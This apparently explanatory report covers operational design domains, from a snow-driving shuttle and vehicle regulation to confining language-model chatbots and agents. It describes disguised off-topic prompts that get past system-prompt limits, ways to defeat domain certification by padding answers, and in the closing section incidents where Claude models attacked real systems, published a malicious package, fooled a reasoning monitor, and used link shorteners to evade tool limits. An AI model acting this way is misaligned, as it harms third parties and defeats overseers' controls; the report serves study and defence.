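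A new attribute also combines with every old one. The team's earlier grid had eight attributes with four bins each, or 65,536 cells. Adding snow depth, with one bin for "none" and three for different depths, gives 262,144. The old tests all fall in the quarter of the grid without snow. Some of the new cells are impossible, such as snow on a road at 35 °C, but others are possible, such as a snowy street after dark with a bus close behind.

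### Supervised tests and a small release

During supervised tests, the team has to count the failures that the safety driver prevented. If the driver brakes for a pedestrian the shuttle failed to detect, no collision occurs, but one would have occurred without the driver.

A small release limits the harm if the tests missed something. For example, five shuttles out of 50 might run in snow for a combined 500 hours during the first winter. If the operator accepts two near misses per 1,000 hours, it should expect one during the trial. It could set a rule in advance to withdraw the shuttles from snow after four. This rule would wrongly reverse an acceptable change about 2% of the time, and would catch a near-miss rate five times the accepted one about 73% of the time. A limit of three would raise the chance of catching that higher rate to about 88%, but would also reverse about 8% of acceptable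 changes. A single serious collision should stop the trial, however few near misses there have been.

Choosing the number beforehand matters because almost any near miss can be excused. After the fourth, someone may argue that the other driver caused two of them, and by then passengers depend on the service.

### Waymo's preparation for snow

Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes a similar process in four steps. The company first studied winter weather, from a light dusting of snow to a whiteout, and the slush, ice and roadside snowbanks that come with it. It then adapted its software to tell snow, slush, ice and ordinary road surface apart, and to adjust speed, acceleration and braking when grip is low. Heaters and an automatic cleaning system keep the sensors clear.

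The third step is validation on public roads, on closed courses and in simulation. On closed courses, Waymo can make a car lose traction on ice without endangering anyone. Its simulations include rare events such as heavy snow in New Orleans. Finally, it expands its service under guidelines for when its cars may operate in local conditions.

Waymo reports "tens of thousands of miles" in snow, including in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra. It also says that over 100 million fully autonomous miles informed the system's design. Even 90,000 snowy miles would be less than 0.1% of that figure, so the snow mileage is the relevant evidence for expanding into snow.

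It is still a lot of driving, but it has to cover many conditions. If Waymo had driven 50,000 miles in snow, split evenly among 40 combinations of surface, snowfall and light, each combination would have 1,250 miles. A perfect record in one combination would show only that failures there were rarer than about one in 420 miles. The post gives no such breakdown, and no failure rates, pass marks or maximum snow depth. It also does not say how many of the snowy miles had a person at the wheel. Outsiders can therefore see that the process is sensible, but they cannot tell whether the cars passed.

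### California's rules

In April 2026, California adopted rules that turn a similar sequence into permit stages. A manufacturer first tests with a safety driver, then without one, and only then applies to offer a commercial driverless service. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* covers the two testing stages, and California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* covers what follows. They set these minimum test distances, in miles:

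| Stage | Most vehicles | Low-speed vehicles | Heavy goods vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a safety driver, before driverless testing | 50,000 | 10,000 | 500,000 |
| Without a driver, before deployment | 50,000 | 10,000 | 500,000 |
| Before a major change to a deployed service | 25,000 | 10,000 | 250,000 |

Low-speed vehicles have a top speed between 20 and 25 mph. The example shuttle would qualify if it could go no faster than its limit of 40 km/h, which is just under 25 mph.

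The manufacturer must drive these miles "throughout" the intended domain, but the rules set no minimum for each condition. A company adding snow could drive most of its 25,000 miles on dry roads. Even if it drove all of them in snow without a failure, it could conclude only that failures happen less than about once every 8,300 miles. The distances are too short to establish safety, so the rules also require a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Before making a major change, a company must update its safety case with data from road tests or simulation.

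Miles driven outside California count towards the minimum only for heavy goods vehicles. Of the 500,000 miles required at each testing stage, up to 400,000 may come from other jurisdictions if the domain there is "the same or comparable". The rest must come from the intended domain in California. The definitions do not cover "comparable", so it is unclear whether miles on a desert motorway in Arizona would count if it differed from one in California only in how often fog forms. Waymo could cite its robotaxis' Michigan miles in a safety case, but could not count them towards the 25,000-mile minimum.

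California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations* lists the changes to a deployed service that need approval first:

- a different SAE level;
- a new type of road;
- a maximum speed more than 15 mph above the approved one;
- a new geographic area;
- removing a restriction, such as one on snow;
- a new make or model of vehicle;
- different days or hours of operation.

The list does not include software updates, so a company could replace its pedestrian detector without filing an amendment, as long as the update made none of the listed changes.

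The department can also make a company scale back its operations by restricting the fleet size, area, types of road, weather or hours, or by requiring a person on board. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) also mentions speed limits. If the department determines that a hazard is imminent, it can impose a restriction immediately. The company can have the restriction lifted by submitting data on how it has fixed the problem. Robotaxi companies must also meet separate requirements from the state's utilities commission, as Inside Global Tech notes.

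### The UN regulation

The UN's vehicle standards forum approved its rules on automated driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules are not yet in force, because governments have until the end of January 2027 to object to the draft the United Nations circulated in July.

The UN rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass or fail criteria, according to Japan's representative in a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* says that the parallel global technical regulation applies the competent-driver standard within the system's domain, so adding snow to the domain would extend that standard to driving in snow.

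Much of the detail about domains is in the accompanying guidance, which experts were still drafting in 2026 and which adds no obligations, according to GRVA. WMG's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposes wording for the safety case that allows for dependencies between the values of attributes as well as between the attributes themselves. The shuttle's lower speed limit for rain after dark is a dependency between values. Another proposal, submitted to GRVA, would let an assessor ask for further tests inside the declared domain, at its edges and beyond them. This would help with expansions, because a company that has just added snow to its domain may have tested mainly in the kinds of snow it expected.

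The first version does not include a standard way to describe a domain. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG* lists this among the topics for later work. Until a standard exists, two manufacturers can both declare "light snow" and mean different things.

### Approving changes in advance

California reviews a major change after the company has tested it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can instead approve some changes to medical AI before the manufacturer has made them, through a predetermined change control plan. Congress gave it explicit authority to do so in 2022. The FDA's guidance of December 2024 divides a plan into a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then release a new version without another application, but only if it passes the agreed tests.

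Caption Guidance, which helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart, has such a plan. The FDA authorised the device in February 2020. For software of this kind, a plan might allow the manufacturer to add another make of ultrasound scanner once its images reach a set quality score. Extending the software from hearts to lungs would change its intended use, so the manufacturer would need to submit a new application.

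Advance approval works when the developer already knows what could go wrong and how to test for it. The shuttle's operator could reasonably ask for advance approval to raise its rain limit from 5 to 6 mm/h after repeating a fixed set of braking and detection tests. It could not write an equally good plan for snow before its first winter of tests, because it would not yet know which tests mattered.

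California's rule is a cruder form of advance approval because it allows a 15 mph increase in top speed without specifying a test. Raising the top speed from 30 to 45 mph needs no amendment, even though it multiplies the braking distance by 2.25.

### When small changes add up

The main objection to stepwise expansion is that steps that each look acceptable can add up to an unacceptable change. Suppose the shuttle's operator accepts any change that raises the failure rate by at most 10% over the previous version. After five such changes, the rate could be 61% higher than at the start.

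Expanding in steps can also leave combinations of conditions untested. In spring, the operator adds a steep street and tests it in dry weather and rain. In autumn, it adds snow but tests that only on the original, flat streets. Both changes pass, but no test covered snow on the steep street, and the shuttle slides there in January.

Comparing each version with a fixed baseline catches small changes that add up. California measures speed increases from the approved permit, so a company that raised its maximum by 10 mph twice would need approval for the second rise. The FDA asks manufacturers to assess the combined effect of all the changes in a plan, as well as each one separately. To find untested combinations of conditions, the team has to recalculate its coverage over the whole domain after every step. That would have shown that the cells for snow on steep streets were empty.

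A periodic review of the whole system would help with both, but California's rules on this are weak. Deployment permits don't expire. Driverless testing permits last two years, but California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that the two years restart whenever the department approves a modification, so a company that has one approved every 18 months would never reach a scheduled renewal.

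The department answers that it receives regular data and can ask about incidents at any time. It also expects manufacturers to refine the safety case throughout the system's life, and an amendment to a deployed service requires a description of the whole updated case, which gives someone an occasion to look at everything together. But the department receives a description of the evidence, not all the evidence, and a reviewer with an application about snow will naturally concentrate on snow. A full review on a fixed date, by people who did not approve the individual steps, would be a better safeguard. It would take the company some time, but far less than a full review after every change.

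## Confining a language model to one stated domain

An instrument or a map can check most of the example shuttle's conditions. A language model takes in text and produces text, and its users can type anything, so a deployer has to define its domain by subject. Suppose a tax office wants a chatbot that answers questions about its personal tax forms and nothing else. It starts with a general-purpose model, which can also write poems and computer code, and has five main ways to confine it:

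| Means | What it limits | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | nothing firmly, though off-topic answers become rarer | a user disguises the request |
| Classifier for requests | which requests reach the model | it misses off-topic requests and refuses valid ones |
| Narrow model | what the model has learned | it answers off-topic questions badly instead of refusing |
| Limits on tools and data | what the system can look up or do | the model still answers from its training |
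| Check on the answer | which answers reach the user | it passes wrong answers that look like tax advice |

*Constraint-Driven Context Engineering* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes constraints that guide an AI system from those that enforce a boundary or help to verify the result. An instruction only guides the model, whereas removing a tool enforces a boundary. For example, a chatbot with no access to the payment system cannot issue a refund, whatever the user types.

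### Instructions in the prompt

The simplest method is a system prompt, which gives the model instructions before the user's message. For *OffTopicEval* (2025), Lei, Gumma and colleagues wrote system prompts for 21 jobs, such as bank helper, listing what the model should answer and what it must refuse. They then asked the model questions that fit the job, exam questions on other subjects, and the same exam questions disguised as part of the job. A disguised question for a tax chatbot might begin, "To fill in box 12, I need to know which planet has the most moons."

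These are some of their results in English:

| Model | Valid questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised ones refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

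The best models did well, but a deployer could not have predicted the results from a model's size or from how it handled plain questions. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Once a model has answered one disguised question, it is also more likely to answer the next. As a human resources helper, Llama-3.3 at first refused 69% of disguised questions. After it had answered one, it refused only 3% of those that followed in the same conversation.

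Lei and colleagues added a reminder after each user message, telling the model to forget the text above and focus on the system prompt. With the reminder, Llama-3.3 refused 85% of disguised off-topic questions, up from 4%, and still accepted 98% of valid ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 94%, up from 37%, but its acceptance of valid questions fell from 97% to 57%. A tax office that tested only off-topic questions would have missed that drop.

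### A classifier for requests

A separate classifier can reject off-topic requests before the model receives them. If it reads each request on its own, an earlier failure in the conversation cannot affect its decision. In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) built one at JPMorgan for a chatbot that answers common questions about a cash management product. They trained a small language model on real valid queries and artificial off-topic ones, then tested it on 154 valid and 46 off-topic queries from people. They also tested GPT-5.2, given only instructions.

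They report accuracy and F1, a score that combines misses and false alarms. The approximate counts below follow from those figures:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Off-topic queries caught, of 46 | Valid queries refused, of 154 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 77% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 with instructions | 72% | 2 | 12 |
| Small trained model | 76% | 22 | 24 |

The trained model was clearly more useful than GPT-5.2, but it accepted half the off-topic queries and refused about one in six valid ones. Accuracy is a misleading measure here, because a classifier that accepted every query would have scored highest. The test was small, but its queries came from a real service and seem to have been much harder to classify than exam questions.

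Some classifiers come with a statistical guarantee. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) describes a way to certify how often a language model acting as a judge misses an attack. The guarantee assumes that requests are random draws from the same mix as the test data, so a change in the users, the attacks or the judge model can invalidate it. It also does not cover attackers who adapt to the judge, such as someone who keeps rewording a refused request.

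### Narrow models and limited data

A developer can also train a model only on data from the domain. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained this way for one engineering problem, the bending of beams. The model is small for a language model, with 37.5 million parameters, and was trained only on physics simulations. It is incompetent at everything else by design. In testing, all its outputs had a valid structure.

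Training a model only on text from its domain limits the harm a user can do with it, because a model that has never seen a recipe for a poison is unlikely to produce a working one. But a model that lacks the knowledge to answer a question won't necessarily decline to answer it. Leitão Filho and colleagues note that developers have to engineer the ability to abstain separately. A model trained only on tax forms might also fail to understand a taxpayer who describes a problem in everyday words.

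Many deployers instead keep the general model and limit the documents it can search. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026) describes an assistant that turns each question and the passages it retrieves into lists of numbers, then calculates the average similarity between the question and the passages. It rejects the question if the average is below 0.3. After the model writes its answer, the assistant runs a second check with a threshold of 0.5.

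Without such checks, limiting a model's documents to one subject does little to keep its answers on that subject. *Certified Domain Consistency for Multi-Domain Retrieval* (2026) reports an experiment in which models answered scientific questions using passages from the wrong domain. Even when every passage came from the wrong domain, the largest model strayed from the question's topic in at most 10% of answers. The subject of an answer seems to depend more on the question than on the documents. If someone asks the tax chatbot for a poem, a library containing only tax guidance will probably not stop it from writing one.

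### Domain certification

Checking the answer has an advantage over checking the request, because an off-topic answer has to contain off-topic material however the user disguises the request. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) use this in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* to derive a bound that holds for every possible prompt.

Let L(y|x) be the probability that a model L gives the answer y to the prompt x, and let F be a set of forbidden answers. They define two certificates:

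- **Atomic certificate:** L is ε_y-atomic-certified for an answer y if L(y|x) ≤ ε_y for every prompt x.
- **Domain certificate:** L is ε-domain-certified with respect to F if it is ε_y-atomic-certified, with ε_y ≤ ε, for every y in F.

F need not contain everything outside the domain. The deployer can leave out harmless nonsense that nobody would try to obtain.

To get these certificates, Emde and colleagues add a small guide model, G, trained only on text from the domain. Their algorithm, VALID, works as follows:

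1. The large model L proposes an answer y to the prompt x.
2. The system counts the answer's tokens, N. A token is a word or part of a word.
3. It accepts the answer if log₂(L(y|x) / G(y)) ≤ kN, where k is a threshold set by the deployer.
4. Otherwise it tries again, up to T times in all, and then abstains.

G(y) is the probability that the guide gives to the answer without seeing the prompt. No prompt can therefore change the guide's score for a given answer. If M is the whole system, then for every prompt x:

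M(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y)

The bound follows from step 3, where the system accepts y only if L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) × G(y). The chance of proposing and accepting y in any one attempt is therefore no higher than that, and the chance over T attempts is at most T × 2^(kN) × G(y). If the system rejects y, the probability of returning it is zero.

#### One answer of 30 tokens

Suppose a user wants the tax chatbot to give a particular 30-token cooking tip. The guide has seen only tax text and gives the tip's tokens an average probability of 1/256, or 2⁻⁸ (a geometric mean). With k = 7 and T = 1, the bound is

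2^(7 × 30) × 1 × 2^(−8 × 30) = 2²¹⁰ × 2⁻²⁴⁰ = 2⁻³⁰

or about one in a billion. At ten requests a second, the chatbot would produce that exact tip less than once every three years on average, even if every request were the best possible attack.

Two prompts show how the check achieves this:

| Prompt | L's average probability per token | Chance that L proposes the tip | Log ratio per token | Result |
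|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Repeat this cooking tip" | 0.9 | 4% | 7.8 | rejected |
| A vaguer request | 0.4 | about 10⁻¹² | 6.7 | accepted |

An attacker normally tries to make an answer as likely as possible. Here, a high likelihood gets the answer rejected, and the system accepts the tip only when L was very unlikely to propose it.

A domain certificate bounds the system's outputs for any input, much as a speed limiter holds the shuttle to 40 km/h in any weather. The shuttle's safety claim applies only inside its domain, and its main purpose is to give assurance that the shuttle operates safely there. The certificate gives no comparable assurance that the system's answers inside the domain are right.

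### How many useful answers it costs

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare, computer science news and medical questions. With k set to reject 10% of valid answers, the bound was below 10⁻¹⁰ for 95% of the out-of-domain answers in each test.

For the medical test, they used Llama-3-8B as the large model and a guide with 184 million parameters, trained on about 200,000 questions and answers from PubMedQA, a medical research collection. The out-of-domain answers came from a general question set. A domain certificate of 10⁻⁵ on those answers meant rejecting 15% of valid ones. They also measured the share of PubMedQA questions for which the large model chose the right option and the check accepted the reference answer:

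| Certificate | Questions right and accepted |
|---|---|
| None | 73.4% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 66.7% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 47.7% |

The stricter certificate therefore loses about a third of the correct answers. Allowing up to five attempts roughly halved the false rejections in many settings and raised the bound only fivefold.

Results were much worse on medical questions from another exam collection, MMLU. The score was 37.1% at ε = 1, which doesn't restrict probability, and 14.1% at ε = 10⁻¹⁰. The guide had learned PubMedQA's style and gave low probabilities to medical text written differently. A tax office might have the same problem if it trained its guide on official forms and then used it to check answers in plain English.

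In a toy test, the guide, a small model trained only on the domain, produced valid results 60–67% of the time, compared with 91–93% for a larger general model. The guide does not need to do the task well, because VALID keeps the larger model's ability and uses the guide only as a check.

#### A better guide model

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models*, start with a guide model pretrained on ordinary language, then train it on examples from inside and outside the domain. One version, PRISM-GA, raises the probability the guide assigns to medical answers and lowers it for others. Another, PRISM-BC, replaces the guide's probability with a classifier's score. The proof still holds because it requires only a positive score that does not depend on the prompt.

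They compared these with the original guide, again on medical questions. The columns for wrong refusals and misses concern answers that the large model wrote:

| Guide | Valid answers refused | Out-of-domain answers missed | Certified score at 10⁻⁵ | Certified score at 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VALID | 9.4% | 9.5% | 31.8% | 0.4% |
| PRISM-GA | 3.1% | 2.4% | 65.5% | 45.1% |
| PRISM-BC | 8.6% | 1.5% | 72.4% | 72.4% |

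Without certification, the score was 72.5%, so PRISM-BC scores almost as high. This measure probably overstates PRISM-BC's performance, because it checks reference answers rather than the answers the model writes for users. At the normal threshold, PRISM-BC refused 0.1% of valid reference answers but 8.6% of valid generated ones.

VALID's scores of 31.8% and 0.4% are far below the 66.7% and 47.7% that Emde and colleagues reported, probably because the set of forbidden answers was different. The least favourable answer in the set determines the threshold for all of them, so a few difficult examples can make the system reject many valid answers. On a collection of real chats, VALID had to refuse more than half of valid answers to get any meaningful certificate. A certificate's ε therefore means little unless the deployer also publishes the forbidden answers it is based on.

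### Where the bound is weak

The bound applies to one exact sequence of tokens, but a user who wants a cooking tip will accept any wording of it. Suppose the 30-token tip has ten places where any of eight phrases would work, giving 8¹⁰ = 2³⁰ versions. If each version has a bound of 2⁻³⁰, the bounds add up to 1, so the certificate does not rule out a prompt that always produces some version of the tip. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that summing the bounds over every forbidden answer is intractable, so they certify the worst single answer in a finite test set.

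*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) makes the opposite trade-off. It bounds the total probability of all the answers that a classifier marks as harmful, but only for one fixed prompt. A tax office would like a bound that covers every prompt and every wording, which neither method provides.

The bound can be weak for short answers. If the guide assigns the same average probability per token to both, a ten-token tip has a bound of 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, while a 60-token tip has a bound of 2⁻⁶⁰.

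They are not safer if most of the text belongs to the domain. Suppose the user gets the chatbot to put 100 tokens of standard tax wording before the 30-token tip, and the guide gives that wording an average probability of 1/4 per token. The bound becomes

2^(7 × 130) × 2⁻²⁰⁰ × 2⁻²⁴⁰ = 2⁴⁷⁰

which is far above 1 and so no limit at all. The check would accept the whole answer, however likely L was to give it. Scoring each sentence separately would make padding less effective, but short sentences have weak bounds.

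Because the guide ignores the prompt, it also gives an answer the same score whatever the question was. Emde and colleagues give the example of "Once a year", which is a sensible answer to how often a tax report is due but terrible advice on how often to shower. Training the large model to repeat the question in its answer would help. PRISM's guides have the same limitation.

An answer can also be on topic and wrong. A small guide may assign "the deadline is 30 June" about the same probability as the same sentence with the correct date. Zhang and colleagues tested this by reversing correct medical answers and having a model write convincing explanations for the reversed versions. VALID scored an AUROC of 0.80 and PRISM-BC scored 0.92, where 1 is perfect. PRISM-BC is a useful filter for this kind of error, but the certificate does not cover false answers that the deployer has not listed as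 forbidden.

A deployer who wants a guaranteed error rate has to withhold some answers. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) proves a minimum for any check, including one that knows which answers are wrong. If a share μ of all answers is wrong, and at most a share α of the answers given may be wrong, the system must withhold at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

If the tax chatbot is wrong 10% of the time and the office will accept errors in 2% of the answers it gives out, it has to withhold at least 8.2% of answers. A real check would withhold more, because it would also reject some correct answers. The office can lower that minimum only by making the model more accurate or by accepting more errors.

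## Whether a domain can be stated for a general-purpose model

A tax office can list the questions its chatbot should answer. The company that trained the underlying model would find it harder to list the model's uses, because other customers use it to write software, summarise medical notes and operate web browsers. It can be argued that nobody can assure such a model without an operational design domain, but also that nobody can write one for it. A middle position is that each deployment of the model has its own domain.

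### The case for a domain

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), a position paper for the security firm Trail of Bits, argues that most AI audits examine a system's general properties without considering where people will use it. A general-purpose model has so many applications, each with its own risks, that evaluating its safety without a domain is intractable. Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no procedure for certifying a generic vehicle that works everywhere.

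Khlaaf's remedy is to choose an application first, then carry out a separate risk assessment for each intended use. Assessors work through five categories and record the hazards that arise from combinations of them. One of the paper's examples is an image classifier for skin cancer whose training data underrepresent some groups, so that it may miss cancers on darker skin:

| Category | What it covers | Entry for the skin cancer classifier |
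|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | 17 sample fields, such as law and finance | human health |
| Users and agents | people who build, use or review the system, or whose data it uses | end user |
| Vector | the part of the system where the hazard arises | training data |
| Protected characteristics | age, disability, language and others | race |
| Assets | data, money, computing equipment and others | data |

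This is a good way to find hazards, but the result is not yet a domain in the sense used for vehicles. "Human health" has no limit that a program could check a request against, so nobody could use it to decide whether a question is inside the domain. Khlaaf also leaves the likelihood of each hazard out of scope, because the design of a machine learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns. A team could fill in the whole table for a medical chatbot and still not know how often the chatbot gives dangerous advice.

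Leaving a general-purpose model's domain unstated does not make the model more dangerous, but it gives the developer less basis for calling it safe. Similarly, one objection in the discussion of *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* is that a metal rod in a car is equally safe whether or not a standard for such rods exists. Using the rod without a standard would still be unwise.

### Intended purpose and out-of-scope uses

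EU law already has a concept close to a domain, called "intended purpose". The EU AI Act defines it as the use the provider intends, including "the specific context and conditions of use", as quoted in CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*. The term comes from product safety law, and it may largely determine which companies have to meet the Act's heaviest requirements. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, the provider informs the deployer of the intended purpose in the instructions for use.

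An intended purpose can be almost as precise as an operational design domain. A provider might state that its system ranks Dutch-language applications for junior office jobs and that a recruiter reads every application. But an intended purpose is defined by what the provider intends, while an operational design domain is supposed to be based on what engineers have designed and tested. A provider can therefore also give "a general assistant" as the intended purpose, which excludes hardly any uses.

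The Act's related term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", also depends on the intended purpose. White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) criticises the definition for not explaining whether the intention is the provider's, the deployer's or a third party's. With a general-purpose model, all three can differ. For example, a developer may sell a model for many uses, a tax office may deploy it to answer questions about forms, and a user may ask it for a poem.

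Developers can also list out-of-scope uses, such as medical diagnosis, in a model's documentation. Such a list works like a permissive domain, in which anything not excluded counts as inside. It also relies on users to comply, as Tesla's manual did. Other documentation mainly describes how a model behaved in tests. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* (2025) focuses on safety evaluations, including whether the model cheats on tests and whether people could misuse it to produce dangerous weapons. These results are useful, but a deployer still has to work out which conditions they apply to.

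### The case against

The argument against stating a domain for a general-purpose model starts from the model accepting any text as input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. That number doesn't by itself rule out a domain, since the example shuttle's cameras can also produce an astronomical number of images. The shuttle's designers can still state a domain because a single condition, such as a limit on rain, covers a vast number of images. Whether the same can be done for a general-purpose model depends on whether similar conditions exist for text.

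The input to a general-purpose model sets its task, so a prompt can change what the model is required to do. If someone asks it to translate a contract, adding a clause is an error, but if someone asks it to draft one, adding clauses is the job. The shuttle must avoid pedestrians in all conditions, even though rain makes this harder. Its safety claim therefore has one requirement for the whole domain, whereas a claim about a general-purpose model would need a different requirement for each task.

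Users also combine tasks. If a developer tests 50 tasks separately, users can still string them into 125,000 sequences of three, or more than 300 million sequences of five. Errors can build up along a sequence, and tasks that are harmless separately can be harmful in combination.

Finally, there are no agreed attributes that predict failure. In *Measured or Real?* (2026), 15 small open models answered 2,365 multiple-choice questions in 32 configurations, which varied the wording, the order of the options and the number of worked examples. One model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, answered 89% correctly on average, and its score varied by only four points, but the questions it got wrong changed from one configuration to another. A single configuration identified which questions were hard for that model with a reliability of 0.58, where 1 is perfect, and no model scored above 0.65. Using all 32 configurations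 raised the figure to 0.98 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, so a tester can find the hard questions by asking them in many ways, but a user normally asks once, in their own words.

#### Easy questions with inconsistent answers

Much stronger models have a related problem. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 prompts that are easy for people, in groups of four closely related versions. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and related versions.

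The same five models scored 100% when one success in several attempts was enough, so they could do the tasks, but not reliably. A developer could not exclude the failures by limiting the domain to tasks that a model can do, because these models could do all of them. How difficult a task is for people is not much help in setting the limits either, since a model that contributes to research mathematics may still miscount mugs.

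These error rates are higher than they would be for ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues used only questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four attempts. Their results also weaken the last step of the case against. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. Any program can check whether a request includes a picture. A deployer who accepted only text would have avoided about three-quarters of the wrong answers on this test, though the rest would still have no obvious boundary around them.

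### Domains that belong to a deployment

SAE International assigns a domain to each driving feature, so one car can have several. The middle position treats a general-purpose model like the car and each product built on it like a driving feature. The tax office's chatbot and a coding assistant built on the same model would each have a domain, but the model by itself would not.

*AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the broader argument that safety depends on the context in which a model is used. They point out that a phishing email can be identical to an ordinary work email about a deadline. The harm is in the linked page, which a model asked to write the email never receives. To make sure the model never helped with phishing, its developer would have to make it refuse to write emails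 at all. An accurate news summary can also mislead people once someone adds a false context.

The argument is mainly about misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor think it applies less strongly to other failures, such as accidents, and they accept exceptions for content that is harmful in any context, such as sexual images of children. The reply *AI safety is sometimes a model property* holds that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or deployment. That seems right. If a developer trains a model to refuse requests for such images, every deployment benefits, but only the tax office can decide how large a refund its assistant may issue.

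Khlaaf's proposal is closer to this position than it seems, because it calls for a separate risk assessment for each intended use, which amounts to assessing deployments.

### Which conditions an operator can check

Suppose the tax office also builds an agent, a model that can take actions with software tools, to help its staff with refunds. Its domain might have these conditions:

| Attribute | Condition | How the office checks it | What the check misses |
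|---|---|---|---|
| Users | members of the refunds team | login | what they want the answer for |
| Tools | three named tools | the agent has no access to others | misuse of a permitted tool |
| Permitted actions | read a record, draft a letter, propose a refund | each tool rejects other commands | a harmful letter |
| Network access | the tax records server only | firewall | private data copied into a letter |
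| Stakes | at most €200 per refund and 100 refunds a day | payment software | harm without a price, such as a false accusation of fraud |
| Human review | a clerk approves each refund | log of approvals | whether the clerk read it |

None of these conditions depends on the subject or wording of a prompt. Software can check the tools, actions and network access on every request, and can check the stakes when they can be expressed as a number. A login identifies an account, but not necessarily the person using it. Review is the hardest to check, because a log records that a clerk clicked a button but not whether the clerk was paying attention. The office could test this by adding some deliberately wrong refunds to the queue, before any money is paid out, and counting how many the clerks catch.

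The domain supports two claims. The first is that, if the payment software works, the agent can pay out at most 100 × €200 = €20,000 a day, whatever anyone types and however badly the model behaves. The second is about ordinary errors. If the agent gets 2% of refunds wrong and the clerks catch 90% of those, one wrong refund will get through every five days on average. The office has to measure the 2% because it depends on the model and on what staff ask it, and it can change with the mix of cases. The argument against a domain applies only to this second claim.

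An operator also has more control over an agent's operating conditions than over a vehicle's. For example, an operator can use a firewall to block an agent's network connections, but can't stop rain from falling on the shuttle's route.

### When the boundary was a sentence in the prompt

A condition that nobody enforces can be false from the start. In September 2026, Anthropic reported on four incidents from cybersecurity tests in which Claude models had to retrieve a secret from a target machine. The models were supposed to be in a simulation, and the prompts told them that they had no internet access. But a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the models broke into real systems. None of the prompts stated which systems were in scope.

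In effect, the tests relied on the models to notice that a condition of the domain had failed. One model decided that it was on a replica of the entire internet and stopped its attack when it realised that it wasn't. Another recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack, because it could reach the company and the name matched the fictional target's. A third repeatedly stated that its surroundings were simulated while publishing a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed. Anthropic concluded that the models had disregarded or misread the evidence and acted recklessly to complete their tasks.

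Training can reduce this behaviour. In a simulated version of one incident, the worst model took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, and two newer ones did so roughly 30% of the time. That is still far too often for the model to be the only barrier. Adding a second model to monitor the first one's reasoning may not be enough either. Anthropic found that one type of monitor would have missed the most serious incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. A firewall avoids this problem because it does not use the model's reasoning to decide what to block.

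The boundary therefore has to be enforced outside the model, and someone has to check the enforcement. A simple activation lock would try to reach a known internet address from inside the test environment and cancel the run if it succeeded. If one environment in 1,000 were misconfigured and this check missed one misconfiguration in 100, one run in 100,000 would start with an open connection. Anthropic believes isolation would have prevented the four incidents, but it calls secure infrastructure only one of several necessary layers and wants its models to behave well when the others fail.

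A model can't be isolated from the internet if its task requires access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given a Claude model internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. Tests like these need finer limits, such as a list of permitted sites and a ban on creating accounts.

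Those limits have to apply to what a tool does. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes less serious cases with minimal effects on the world. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its web-fetching tool. If a limit checks only the address a model types, a shortened link can hide the real destination, so the check should cover the server the tool finally connects to.

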